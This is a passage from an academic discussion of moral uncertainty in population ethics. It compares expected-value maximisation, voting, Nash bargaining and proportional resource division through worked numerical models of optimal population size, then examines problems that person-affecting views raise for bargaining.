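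Suppose a person with r units of resources has a lifetime welfare of 100 − 100/r. One unit gives a person zero welfare, and each further unit helps less than the one before. On a person-affecting view that counts 10 billion people, no endowment can be worth more than 1,000 billion. On the total view, the best way to use a very large endowment is to give each person 2 units. Everyone then has a welfare of 50, and each unit adds 25 to the total. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 10, the best allocation is about 2.2 units each, which gives everyone a welfare of 55 and makes each unit worth about 20. On these last two views, doubling the endowment doubles its value, as long as there is room for more people.

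Now suppose that the endowment is 20 quadrillion units and the agent has equal credence in the total view and the person-affecting view. The person-affecting share is a million units for each living person, which would give each a welfare of 99.9999. If the view's representative kept only a thousandth of that share, each living person's welfare would still be 99.9, and the rest of the share could support about 5 quadrillion people at a welfare of 50. The outcome would then be close to the best possible according to each view.

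This makes division attractive when the stakes are astronomical, but more resources of the same kind would be almost useless to the person-affecting representative. It could instead ask for resources in the near future, while they are scarce and living people can benefit from them, or for protection from risks that the total view's representative would otherwise take. One of Lloyd's cases has the same structure. The representatives of two theories with equal credence each control 50 units now and 50 later. The most valuable option on one theory is available only now, and the most valuable option on the other is available only later. If the representatives spend separately, the result is worth 750 on each theory, but it is worth 1,100 on each if each representative controls all 100 units in the period that matters most on its theory.

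If the person-affecting view is completely satiated, so that it could gain nothing in return, the market doesn't determine who gets its surplus. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a man is torn between Singer's demanding view of charity and a common-sense view that lets him either donate his savings or buy a car. They conclude that the man may do either, because the Singerian representative has nothing to offer the common-sense one. That much freedom is sensible when the choice is about a car, but with a satiated person-affecting view it would let the agent either use the surplus to support quadrillions of extra people or leave it unused.

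The argument also assumes that additional resources eventually do less for living people. If every additional unit could give them another good year of life, their welfare would keep rising in proportion to the endowment, and more resources would always be better on the person-affecting view too.

### Choices that cannot be divided

For a choice between separate options, Lloyd and the joint article give each theory a lottery ticket instead of a share. The representatives can still make contracts before the draw. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent is evenly split on whether a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's or a quarter as much. Blocking one shaft saves every animal in it but drowns those in the other. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries.

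| Option | Value if canaries count equally | Value if canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Lottery without a deal | 15 | 7.5 |

Blocking neither shaft is better than the lottery on both theories, so the representatives agree to it instead of holding the draw. But for the agent with credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 who must choose Small, Medium or Large, no deal improves on the lottery for every view. She must either run the lottery or take its most likely result, which is Small. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open which method to use. They report that one author finds it plausible to randomise over life and death, while another finds it wildly unattractive.

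Lloyd reduces the role of chance by holding a separate lottery for each indivisible unit. If humanity had 100,000 planets to allocate and the agent had 20 per cent credence in the total view, that view's representative would almost certainly win between 19,500 and 20,500 of them. Separate lotteries don't help with a single decision that comes before all the others, such as whether to settle space at all.

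Plant would rather have the theories' representatives trade favours over time. The representative of a theory with more credence could insist on getting its way in one decision, but the other representative might then refuse to cooperate later, when its resources would be more useful. So the stronger side has a reason to give way when it cares little about the outcome. As with vote trading, this works only if the weaker side will have something to offer later.

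### When one view's spending is terrible on another

Each representative may spend its share on something that is bad according to another theory. Suppose the total view's representative plans to create 200 billion people with a welfare of 5 each. The plan would be worth 1,000 billion on the total view and −1,000 billion on a critical-level view with a level of 10. If the same resources could instead support 80 billion people with a welfare of 12 each, the switch would mean a loss of only 40 billion on the total view and a gain of 1,160 billion on the critical-level view. Both representatives would be better off if the critical-level representative gave the other a small amount of resources in return for switching.

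The critical-level representative would give up resources to prevent something it thinks nobody should do. Lloyd accepts this feature of markets, and illustrates it with someone who knows embarrassing facts about a neighbour and can sell a promise to keep quiet. In the version by Kaczmarek and colleagues, a representative cannot improve its terms by threatening to do something its theory does not favour, because the disagreement point assumes that each representative spends its share as its own theory recommends. But the representative of a theory that does recommend something terrible still receives resources for refraining, and if that theory has most of the credence, the others may not have enough to offer.

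Societies ban some harmful uses of property. An agent could similarly forbid spending that any of her theories condemns strongly enough, but she would then have to compare the strength of condemnation across theories, which the market was meant to avoid. If she instead banned spending that any theory condemned, however weakly, anti-natalism alone would rule out creating anyone.

### Why should credence determine a share?

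One objection to all three versions is that they assume, rather than show, that a theory with a 40 per cent chance of being true is entitled to 40 per cent of the money. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's approach, credence determines bargaining power, and the division of money depends on the bargain. A defender can reply that proportional shares are at least as natural a starting point as using credences as exponents in a product. Lloyd's appeal to fair shares is stronger when the shares belong to people who disagree, as they might in an extrapolation scheme.

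MEC provides a more direct argument against splitting. Suppose that, on a common scale, a dollar does five times as much good in the cause a theory favours as in the other cause. If the banker gives h per cent of her money to global health, the values are:

health theory = 5h + (100 − h) = 100 + 4h

future theory = h + 5(100 − h) = 500 − 4h

expected value = 0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h

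Expected value rises with every dollar that goes to health. Giving everything to health has an expected value of 340, while the proportional split has 308, about 9 per cent less. Splitting would maximise expected value only if returns diminished at the right rate, or if the two causes were equally good in expectation.

Lloyd replies that moral uncertainty differs from ordinary uncertainty. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect good and bad luck to average out, but a false moral theory is false every time. This is true, but some ordinary uncertainty works the same way. Someone who keeps making the same bet on the thousandth digit of π is also right every time or wrong every time, and nobody thinks she should spread her money over the digits in proportion to their probability.

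The intuition in favour of splitting may also be unreliable. Lloyd cites evidence that many investors divide their savings equally among whatever funds their provider offers, so they may put four fifths of their money into bonds if the list has four bond funds and one stock fund. In some experiments, people also divide their spending in proportion to the probabilities when only facts are uncertain, which Lloyd regards as a bias. He answers that his own intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better. Readers who do not share that intuition have less reason to accept the rule, although they may still value its resistance to overpowering.

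That resistance depends on ignoring stakes. If the banker moved her credence from a theory to a version on which everything matters a hundred times as much, the division would stay the same. Lloyd defends this by denying that values can be compared between theories, and supports the claim with a case much like Greaves and Ord's comparison of the total and average views. If the population grew from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness fell by half, and a unit counted the same on both views, the change would matter 12 billion times as much on the total view. Raising the value of a unit on the average view leads to equally implausible results in other cases. This shows that no fixed exchange rate between these two views is plausible in every case, but it doesn't rule out comparisons between more similar theories, such as the total and critical-level views.

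Plant raises a different problem, that representatives have an interest in what the agent comes to believe. If studying philosophy might reduce her credence in a theory, its representative has a reason to oppose her studying. Lloyd avoids this by stipulating that each representative is certain its own theory is true, and so expects any reliable inquiry to support it. In the case with the three goods, both representatives would give up to 100 units of value to consult an infallible oracle, which is also the most that MEC would recommend giving up. They agree only because each is sure the oracle will support its theory, so the method's good result depends on a mistake that at least one of them must be making.

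### Worldview diversification in philanthropy

The best-known attempt to divide resources this way is by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It directed more than $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In an earlier account of its priorities, Open Philanthropy distinguished a worldview focused on the long-term future from two with shorter horizons, one concerned only with humans and the other also with animals. It expected that judging all grants on one scale would put nearly all its money behind a single worldview, which it wanted to avoid.

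Coefficient Giving's current policy, set out in *Worldview Diversification*, distinguishes four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. Each combines moral views with beliefs about how to achieve change. The organisation generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, but says it has no precise formula. It also thinks smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area, whereas Proportionality applies to any budget.

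Part of the case for dividing resources among worldviews is diminishing returns. The best opportunities in each area run out, so a very large funder can do more good by moving to the next area. A follower of maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) could accept this argument. The other part is the claim that there is no common scale for comparing the worldviews. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* adds that dividing the money honours an agreement people would have made before they knew who would be rich. That argument concerns fairness between people, so it does not support dividing resources according to one person's credences.

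Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that fixed budgets can also miss opportunities for trade. Suppose a million dollars buys 10 units of good for animals this year and 5 next year, while for global health it buys 5 this year and 10 next year. If each area has the same budget every year, moving a million dollars of animal spending from next year to this year, and a million dollars of health spending from this year to next year, would gain 5 units in each area without changing total spending in either year. Sempere thinks that trading between worldviews would probably fix the flaw, but that finding the trades would take more work to estimate and compare results across areas.

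## What population size each procedure selects in a worked model

Voting, bargaining and dividing resources can each seem reasonable but lead to very different population sizes. To compare them, suppose an agent must choose the size of one future population. The model below is an illustration, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

Ten billion people already exist, and the agent can add others up to a capacity of K billion. Resources are fixed and everyone gets an equal share, so when N billion people live, each has a welfare of

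w = 10(1 − N/K)

Welfare is close to 10 when the population is small compared with capacity, and it falls linearly to 0 at capacity. In the main case K is 100,000, enough room for 100 trillion people.

| View | Value (billions) | Best population (billions) | Welfare at that population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Nw | 50,000 | 5 |
| Critical-level, level 4 | N(w − 4) | 30,000 | 7 |
| Person-affecting | 10w | 10 | almost 10 |

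The best population is half of capacity on the total view and three tenths of capacity on the critical-level view. On the person-affecting view, every newcomer leaves the 10 billion people who count with less, so it is best to add no one.

Greaves's *Optimum population size* surveys economic models with this structure. On the total view, the optimum is the point where adding 1 per cent more people lowers average welfare by 1 per cent. Greaves points out that, despite the Repugnant Conclusion, people at this optimum usually have lives that are more than barely worth living. In the model used here, their average welfare is half the maximum.

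### Results when everyone shares the same resources

Suppose the agent has equal credence in the three views. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), with a unit of welfare worth the same on every view, she maximises the sum of the three values:

10N(1 − N/K) + N(6 − 10N/K) + 100(1 − N/K)

The sum is highest when N = 0.4K − 2.5, which is 39,997.5 billion people. The merged critical-level view, with a critical level of 2, would by itself select 0.4K. The person-affecting view lowers that population by only 2.5 billion, or about one part in 16,000, even though she gives it a third of her credence.

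If her credence in the person-affecting view is p and she divides the rest equally between the other two views, she chooses a population of 0.4K − 5p/(1 − p). When p is 98 per cent, she still chooses 39,755 billion, only 245 billion below 0.4K. She keeps the population at 10 billion only if her combined credence in the other two views is below about 1 in 8,000.

Range normalisation removes this advantage. Populations above 50,000 billion are worse than 50,000 billion on every view, so the Pareto frontier runs from 10 to 50,000 billion. Value along the frontier varies by about 250,000 on the total view, 90,000 on the critical-level view and 50 on the person-affecting view. Equalising these ranges multiplies the person-affecting view's values by about 5,000 relative to the total view's, and the recommended population falls to 28,700 billion.

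A series of majority votes between pairs of population sizes selects 30,000 billion, the size the critical-level view ranks highest. Each view ranks sizes lower the further they are from its own best one in either direction, so the votes don't cycle. The critical-level view's best size lies between those of the other views, so no other size can beat it by majority vote.

For the Nash rule with the anti-utopia disagreement point, the agent measures each view's gain from its worst value on the frontier. If we ignore the 10 billion people who already exist, who make almost no difference at this scale, the gains are proportional to N(K − N), N(0.6K − N) and 0.5K − N. Their product is highest when

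2/N = 1/(K − N) + 1/(0.6K − N) + 1/(0.5K − N)

The solution is about 0.247K, or 24,700 billion people with a welfare of 7.5.

| Procedure | K = 100,000, equal credences | K = 100,000, credences 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | K = 100, equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC in welfare units | 40,000 | 38,000 | 37.5 |
| Pairwise majority vote | 30,000 | Tie | 30 |
| MEC with range normalisation | 28,700 | 21,800 | 30 |
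| Nash, anti-utopia point | 24,700 | 19,200 | 28.4 |
| Nash, random-dictator point | 22,900 | 15,000 | 27.1 |
| Proportional-chance vote, no deal | Lottery over 10, 30,000 and 50,000 | The same populations with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Lottery over 10, 30 and 50 |

The populations are in billions, and the credences in the second case are for the total, critical-level and person-affecting views in that order.

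The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects an even smaller population than the Nash rule. One way to extend it to three parties is to maximise the smallest share that any view gets of its largest possible gain. With the views treated equally and the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, this selects about 19,100 billion people. The total and person-affecting views then each get 62 per cent of their largest possible gain, and the critical-level view gets 87 per cent.

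### Why the lottery is the worst way to compromise

If the delegates in a proportional-chance vote make no deal, they expect a lottery that gives populations of 10 billion, 30,000 billion and 50,000 billion a one-third chance each. Newberry and Ord's agent would instead choose the option with the most votes, but here all three options tie.

The average of the three populations is about 26,670 billion. If she chose that number for certain, existing people would have the same expected welfare as in the lottery, because their welfare falls linearly as the population grows. The outcome would be much better on the other two views, because the lottery sometimes leaves nearly all the resources unused and sometimes overshoots the critical-level view's best population.

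| View | Value of the lottery | 26,670 billion for certain | 22,900 billion for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 153,400 | 195,600 | 176,600 |
| Critical-level | 46,700 | 88,900 | 85,000 |
| Person-affecting | 73.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 |

The last column shows the Nash result with the lottery as the disagreement point. This result is better than the lottery by all three standards. Choosing the average population would give the person-affecting view no gain, so the Nash procedure selects a smaller population, in which existing people have more.

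Any population between about 18,900 and 26,670 billion is better than the lottery on every view. The two Nash results and the Kalai-Smorodinsky result fall in this range. The other procedures lead to larger populations, which are worse than the lottery on the person-affecting view. For example, existing people have a welfare of 7 after the majority vote but can expect 7.3 from the lottery.

This also explains why the Nash rule selects a definite population here but selected a coin toss in the choice between Small and Large. With a continuous range of populations, the Pareto frontier is curved, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that bargains on a curved frontier tend to give each theory a fairly high proportion of what it could get.

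### What changes with scale and credence

Now suppose that capacity is 100 billion people instead of 100 trillion. That is still more than most estimates of Earth's carrying capacity. Of the 65 estimates in a survey that Greaves cites, half are between 5 and 14 billion and only ten are above 48 billion.

With equal credences, the recommendations are much closer together in the small world because existing people already take up a tenth of capacity, so their interests are no longer tiny compared with everyone else's. For procedures that select a single population, the recommendations range from 27 to 38 billion. Between the ends of the frontier, value varies by 160 on the total view and 40 on the person-affecting view, a ratio of 4 to 1, compared with about 5,000 to 1 when capacity is 100 trillion.

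Under MEC, scale mainly changes how much credence matters. In the small world, an agent adds nobody if it has more than about 86 per cent credence in the person-affecting view and divides the rest equally among the other views. In the large world, even 98 per cent credence in the person-affecting view has almost no effect.

Normalisation and bargaining both respond to credence at any scale, but differently. With 98 per cent credence in the person-affecting view and 1 per cent in each of the others, range-normalised MEC keeps the population at 10 billion even in the large world. The Nash rule with the anti-utopia point selects about 1,000 billion people with a welfare of 9.9, because adding nobody would leave no gain on the other two views and make the Nash product zero.

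Changing the credences from equal to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 lowers the population that MEC selects by only 5 per cent, but lowers the one that the Nash rule with the random-dictator point selects by about a third. The person-affecting view now has exactly half the seats, so a majority vote between 10 billion and any larger population is a tie. In a proportional-chance vote without a deal, 10 billion gets the most votes and wins.

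With equal credences and a large capacity, Nash bargaining selects a population that is a roughly fixed fraction of that capacity, so if capacity grew tenfold, the recommended population would grow about tenfold too. Bargaining resists overpowering by protecting a share of the person-affecting view's possible gain, but it does not keep the population near 10 billion.

### When existing people can have separate resources

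So far, every new person lowers the welfare of existing people. The disagreement becomes much easier to resolve if the agent can set resources aside for existing people. One unit of resources is the amount that supports a person at a welfare of 0, and a person with q units has a welfare of 10(1 − 1/q). When everyone has an equal share, q is K/N, which gives the straight line used above.

Suppose the agent reserves R billion units for the 10 billion existing people, which gives each of them a welfare of 10(1 − 10/R). New people share the remaining K − R billion units. If their number is a fraction y of the maximum those units could support, each has a welfare of 10(1 − y).

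Under MEC with equal credences, y is 0.4. An extra unit for new people raises expected value by about 1.07, while an extra unit for existing people raises it by 1,000/R², because all three views count their welfare. These gains are equal when R is about 31, so existing people get about 3 units each and have a welfare of 6.7, compared with 2.5 units and a welfare of 6 for new people. Any additional capacity would go entirely to new people.

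With the anti-utopia point, the Nash product is approximately proportional to

(K − R)² × y(1 − y) × y(0.6 − y) × (50 − 1,000/R)

The product is highest when y is 0.355 and R is about 1,005. Existing people get 1 per cent of all resources, or about 100 units each, and their welfare is 9.9. The other 99 per cent supports about 35,100 billion new people.

| Procedure | Reserve (billions of units) | Existing people's welfare | New people (billions) | New people's welfare |
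|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC in welfare units | 31 | 6.7 | 40,000 | 6.0 |
| MEC with range normalisation | 1,030 | 9.9 | 34,900 | 6.5 |
| Nash, anti-utopia point | 1,005 | 9.9 | 35,100 | 6.4 |
| Nash, random-dictator point | 870 | 9.9 | 36,300 | 6.3 |

Under the Nash rule with the anti-utopia point, the shared version achieves 74 per cent of the best possible value on the total view, 97 per cent on the critical-level view and 75 per cent on the person-affecting view. With a reserve for existing people, the figures are 91, 96 and 99 per cent. The critical-level view does slightly worse with the reserve because when resources are shared, the person-affecting view also opposes the largest populations. Once existing people have their reserve, the person-affecting view has little influence on how the total and critical-level views bargain over the rest.

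MEC also becomes easier to accept, because protecting existing people no longer requires preventing the creation of new people. With 98 per cent credence in the person-affecting view and 1 per cent in each of the others, the agent would reserve 177 billion units for existing people, giving them a welfare of 9.4. The rest would still support nearly 40 trillion people.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* proposes a similar compromise between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans. In its example, the digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. This split is about 99.99 per cent as good as the best option on the total view, and the paper suggests that it could be more than 90 per cent as good as the best from an ordinary human perspective. It mentions uncertainty about population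 ethics as one reason to set aside resources for existing humans, even for someone who thinks the digital minds would probably use them better.

Such a small share is enough only if total resources are vast. In the model, 0.01 per cent of resources is one unit for each existing person, which gives them a welfare of 0. If total resources were a hundred times larger, the same percentage would give them a welfare of 9.9.

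The agreement also has to last when newcomers outnumber existing people, by about 3,500 to 1 in the Nash result. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* says it is harder to keep one side from trampling the other than to describe a future in which both do well. It suggests creating a supermajority of digital minds motivated to uphold the agreement, including when they design their successors.

A different disagreement point can make the reserve far too large. Kaczmarek and colleagues start the bargain from proportional spending, where each view controls a third of the resources. The person-affecting view's third gives existing people a welfare of 9.997. Applying the Nash rule from there would raise that share to about 35 per cent and their welfare by about 0.0001. There would be only 26,500 billion new people, and the value on the total view would be about 158,000 instead of 227,000.

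Because the Nash rule doesn't depend on the units in which each view measures value, and the person-affecting view has almost nothing left to gain, the rule selects an outcome that is much worse on the other views for a tiny increase in existing people's welfare. Separate resources make a good compromise available, but the agent could still choose a disagreement point that leads to a different outcome.

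### Which results depend on the assumptions

Two changes to the shared-resources model show how much its results can change. The first raises the critical level from 4 to 6. The second changes the welfare curve to 10(1 − (N/K)³), so welfare stays high until the population is close to capacity. Both versions use a capacity of 100,000 and equal credences, and the Nash rule uses the anti-utopia point.

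| Procedure | Original model | Critical level of 6 | Curved welfare line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC in welfare units | 40,000 | 35,000 | 58,500 |
| Pairwise majority vote | 30,000 | 20,000 | 53,100 |
| MEC with range normalisation | 28,700 | 21,300 | 44,600 |
| Nash, anti-utopia point | 24,700 | 20,700 | 42,400 |

The population sizes depend on both assumptions. The majority result is especially sensitive to the critical level, because it matches the critical-level view's best population whenever that view is in the middle. In all three versions, MEC in welfare units selects the largest population, and the Nash rule selects a smaller one than range-normalised MEC does, but these three comparisons don't prove that this order always holds.

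Both welfare curves belong to a family that Greaves describes as common in economics, in which a coefficient sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. The coefficient is 2 for the straight line and 4 for the curved one, and she treats values from 1.5 to 4 as plausible. Below 2, the first people added reduce existing people's welfare more than later ones do. The person-affecting view would then favor a lottery between a small and a large population over the certainty of a population of their average size, so a bargain might again involve chance.

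The model also assumes that new people never help existing ones. Greaves expects average welfare to rise with population at first, because a very small society cannot support specialists such as doctors and printers, and to fall later because of crowding and scarcity. If average welfare were still rising at 10 billion people, further growth would be good even on the person-affecting view, up to a point.

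The results for the Nash rule depend heavily on the disagreement point. In the original model, the Nash result rises from 24,700 to 32,600 billion if the agent takes the worst values from every population up to capacity, instead of only those on the Pareto frontier. The same change raises the range-normalised result from 28,700 to 35,000 billion. A world filled to capacity, where nobody has any welfare, is a bad option on every view, but including it makes the losses of existing people at moderate populations look small. If the agent instead uses no growth as the disagreement point, the Nash rule adds nobody, just as it allowed only Small in the choice among the three futures.

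Some results depend on fewer assumptions. MEC recommends a population close to the merged critical-level view's ideal whenever existing people are a tiny fraction of those who could live, unless the agent has almost no credence in the total and critical-level views. A bargain that uses the lottery as its disagreement point is never worse than the lottery on any view, because the rule excludes options that any view ranks below the lottery. Whether the bargain can be better than the lottery on every view depends on the welfare curve.

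### Published models of optimal population

Economists have studied optimal population for more than a century, and Greaves reports that the early literature almost always maximised average welfare, although Henry Sidgwick had argued for maximising the total. If resources are fixed and welfare always rises with consumption, the best population on the average view is one person. On the total view, with welfare curves of the kind above, each person should consume between about 1.5 and 2.25 times the amount at which life has zero welfare, and 2 times that amount in the original model.

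The economist Partha Dasgupta added time to this problem in 1969. In his model, people can save part of what they produce to increase later production. The aim is to maximise total welfare, usually giving more weight to earlier welfare. If doubling both capital and population always doubles output, the best population grows or shrinks at a constant rate. If doubling both always yields less than double the output, the best population approaches a steady size. Consumption in that steady state is the same multiple of the zero-welfare level as in the model with fixed resources. The single population in the worked example could therefore represent the steady state reached over time, though the example leaves out saving, technical progress and environmental damage.

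These results do not determine how many people there should be. In an example from Greaves, a single combination of economic and welfare parameters determines the optimal population on the total view. The optimum is about 500 trillion people when that combination equals 6,300, and 10 billion when it equals 420. A fifteenfold change in the combination therefore changes the optimum about 50,000-fold, far more than any change of procedure did with equal credences.

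*Optimal Population in a Finite Horizon* (2016) plots total welfare against the lowest utility, which a maximin criterion maximises. In one scenario, the best schedule for total welfare has a total of 62.2 and a minimum of 1.00, while the best maximin schedule has a total of 61.0 and a minimum of 1.04. Moving from the first to the second raises the minimum by 4 per cent and lowers the total by 2 per cent. These schedules are so close that the choice of bargaining rule would hardly matter in this scenario, whereas the best outcomes on the three views in the worked example are very far apart.

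Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, argue that total and average welfare often favour the same policies in practice. In their example, welfare per person rises every year while the population shrinks. Slowing the decline raises total welfare because more people live, and it raises average welfare because a larger share of them live later, when welfare is higher. If welfare per person grows by 1 per cent a year, the average across all lives is twice the present level when the population shrinks by 2 per cent a year, and three times the present level when it shrinks by 1.5 per cent.

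That agreement depends on population growth not lowering welfare per person. Kuruc and colleagues acknowledge that when growth does lower it, as in the worked example, the total and average criteria disagree about optimal population. The criteria they compare count future people, so their result does not show that slowing population decline is better on a person-affecting view. Greaves and Ord likewise note that rising living standards can make continued human existence good on the average view, but warn that not every practical question has such a convenient answer.

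When the criteria disagree, Kuruc and colleagues recommend a general welfare formula with adjustable settings. One setting is the critical level, another determines how much population size matters, from not at all on the average view to fully on the total view, and others reflect concern about inequality. Researchers can vary these settings to see where the recommended policy changes. They can then identify robust policies without assigning a credence to each view, but they get no single recommendation when the best policy depends on the settings. None of these models includes credence weights or bargaining between rival views. The models can supply realistic welfare curves for a procedure that includes either, but they don't determine how to compromise between the populations that each view ranks first.

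## Whether a person-affecting view can be represented in a bargain

The worked model gave the person-affecting view a simple formula, the welfare of a fixed group of 10 billion people. A Nash bargain needs every party to have a complete ranking with meaningful value differences. Several well-known person-affecting views fail this condition, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that they do not know how to adapt bargaining theory to theories that fail it.

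### Necessitarianism and the menu of options

Necessitarianism counts only the people who exist in every available option, so adding an option can remove people from the count. Suppose 10 billion people are alive, and another 10 billion will be born whether the agent chooses Spend or Save. Under a third option, Halt, nobody else is ever born.

| | Spend | Save | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of each living person | 80 | 70 | 75 |
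| Welfare of each person in the next generation | 20 | 60 | None exist |
| Value on the total view (billions) | 1,000 | 1,300 | 750 |
| Necessitarian value if Halt is unavailable (billions) | 1,000 | 1,300 | – |
| Necessitarian value if Halt is available (billions) | 800 | 700 | 750 |

Without Halt, both views favour Save and there is nothing to bargain over. Adding Halt introduces an option in which the next generation never exists, so the necessitarian delegate switches to Spend. If the agent has equal credence in the two views and uses the anti-utopia point, the Nash rule selects a coin toss between Spend and Save.

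Halt is worse than Spend on both views, so it is off the Pareto frontier, like Abdullah's rat experiments. But leaving it out of the disagreement point does not help here, because having Halt on the menu changes the values of the other two options. Anyone who can add options can therefore decide whose welfare the necessitarian delegate defends.

One possible solution is to use a fixed set of options. In *Vive la Différence?*, a paper on combining moral theories that differ in structure, Tarsney distinguishes narrow procedures, which assess only the options at hand, from broad ones, which assess all possible options once and for all. A broad necessitarian would count only people who exist in every possible future. Some possible futures contain no further births, so only people already alive would count, and the view would become presentism. The drawback is that it would then give no weight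 to the next generation's interests, even in a choice between Spend and Save, where that generation will exist either way.

Necessitarianism is not the only person-affecting view with this trouble. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, considers narrow views, which permit an agent to create Amy with a welfare of 1 when she could instead have created a different person, Bobby, with a welfare of 100. A third option then becomes available, which is to create both with a welfare of 10. A narrow view has three possible responses:

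- Creating Amy at 1 is still permissible, although creating both would be better for her and would add only a good life.
- Creating both is permissible, although it cuts Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 for the sake of an extra mediocre life.
- Only creating Bobby at 100 is permissible, so adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy.

Thornley finds all three implausible. The last is the kind of menu dependence that Halt caused, and a narrow view can avoid it only by accepting one of the other two.

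### Presentism and the passage of time

Presentism counts the people who exist when the agent chooses, so its delegate represents more people after every birth. Suppose 10 billion people are alive now and another 10 billion will be born over the next thirty years, whatever the agent does. The agent will then have resources that she could use either to raise the welfare of each of these younger people from 20 to 50 or to found settlements for 50 billion additional people with a welfare of 10. Neither use affects anyone alive today.

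On the total view, the settlements are worth 500 billion and helping the younger generation is worth 300 billion. On presentism, both are worth nothing today. The presentist delegate will therefore agree to the settlements in return for any benefit to living people, such as one extra unit of welfare each, and the total view's delegate will gladly accept. Thirty years later, the younger generation exists, so its welfare matters on presentism. Keeping the agreement would then mean a loss of 300 billion, so the presentist delegate will want to cancel it. If the total view's delegate foresees this, there will be no deal, even though both delegates would gain from one today.

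Binding agreements would allow the deal. This resembles resolute choice in decision theory, in which an agent adopts a long-term plan and keeps to it even when she would otherwise have chosen differently. But it commits her to sacrificing existing people for potential ones, which will be wrong by presentist standards when the time comes.

Another repair is to fix the constituency at a date, such as by counting everyone alive when the bargain begins. This gives the view a stable set of values, as in the worked model, but someone born a day later never counts. After a century nearly everyone in the constituency is dead, so the delegate has votes but almost nothing left to defend. This hardly matters if humanity makes one irreversible choice, but a great deal if it makes a series of them. The agent could instead add delegates for presentism as it will be at later dates. But the bargain's outcome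 would then determine whom those delegates represent, so nobody could list the parties before it began.

Past choices cause a related problem for wide views, which require the agent to create Bobby at 100 instead of Amy at 1. Like all person-affecting views, they also permit her to create Amy rather than nobody, and to create nobody rather than Bobby. If she faces these two choices in sequence, she can create Amy and later decline to create Bobby, reaching the forbidden outcome by two steps that each looked permissible.

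Thornley imagines an agent who makes each of two choices with its own lever. If a wide view permits her to pull both levers in turn, it must still forbid her to pull them together when somebody has tied them. If it forbids both, it may require a parent who had a child long ago to have a second, happier one. A delegate for a wide view could treat joined and separate motions alike by judging only complete histories, including all earlier births. But the delegate's position on a new child would then depend on births decades ago, even though those births make no difference to anyone the new choice affects.

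### Neutrality as incomparability

Some philosophers interpret neutrality about adding happy people to mean that the larger population is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, nor equally good. *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel 2015) examines a view of this kind called critical-band utilitarianism. It replaces the single critical level with a range. One future is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 50, the values of Small, Medium and Large (in billions) include the following.

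| Critical level | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 700 | 2,000 | −5,000 |
| 50 | 300 | −2,000 | −45,000 |

Each future ranks first at some level, so none is better than any other. They are not equally good either. If they were, raising everyone in Medium from 30 to 31 would make Medium better than Large, but Large would still rank higher at level 0. As Nebel points out, no single number can represent the difference in value between two such options, because a positive or negative number would make one of them better and zero would make them equally good. Ralf Bader's more radical proposal, which Nebel also discusses, makes all populations of different sizes incomparable.

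The agent could give the party a set of utility functions, one for each critical level. She must then decide what counts as a gain for it. If a deal must not involve a loss at any level, the party blocks every move away from the default, because each of the three futures ranks first at some level. If she averages the functions with equal weight, the result is the same as using a single critical level of 25. Small then beats Medium by 550 billion to 500 billion, and adding someone with a welfare of 20 makes things worse when it was supposed to be neutral. She could also treat each level as a separate party with a share of the credence, but each party would oppose adding happy people whose welfare is below its level, so none of them would be neutral.

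Nebel defends John Broome's objection that the range is ad hoc, which is a reason to have less credence in the view. Incomparability usually comes from a conflict between different values. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, for example, had to choose between fighting in the Second World War and staying home to care for his mother. Adding happy people seems only to produce more of one value, so it is unclear why the result should be hard to compare.

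### Using votes instead of utilities

Theories also differ in structure in ways other than gaps. Tarsney notes that a theory might rank options without measuring how much better one is than another, or might only sort them into permissible and impermissible. He considers three ways to combine such theories with ones that assign numbers: add structure to the less structured theories, ignore structure that not all theories share, or combine the theories in stages.

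MacAskill proposes using a Borda count to score options under theories that only rank them. An option gets a point for every option the theory ranks below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it. The agent weights these scores by her credence in each theory and adds them up. With credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the total, critical-level and person-affecting views, Small and Medium tie on 0.6 and Large scores −1.2. Adding a slightly worse copy of Small, in which everyone has a welfare of 79, makes Small beat Medium by 1.6 to 0.6. Adding instead a slightly worse copy of Medium, in which everyone has a welfare of 29, makes Medium win by the same margin.

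MacAskill would combine these scores with the values of other theories by variance normalisation, which favours theories with many ties. In an example from Tarsney, ten theories agree on the best 100 of a million options. Nine of them also rank the rest, while the tenth treats the rest as equally bad. After rescaling, the tenth theory's preferences among the best 100 count nearly 60 times as much as those of another theory with the same credence. A person-affecting view that is indifferent between many large populations could gain influence in the same way.

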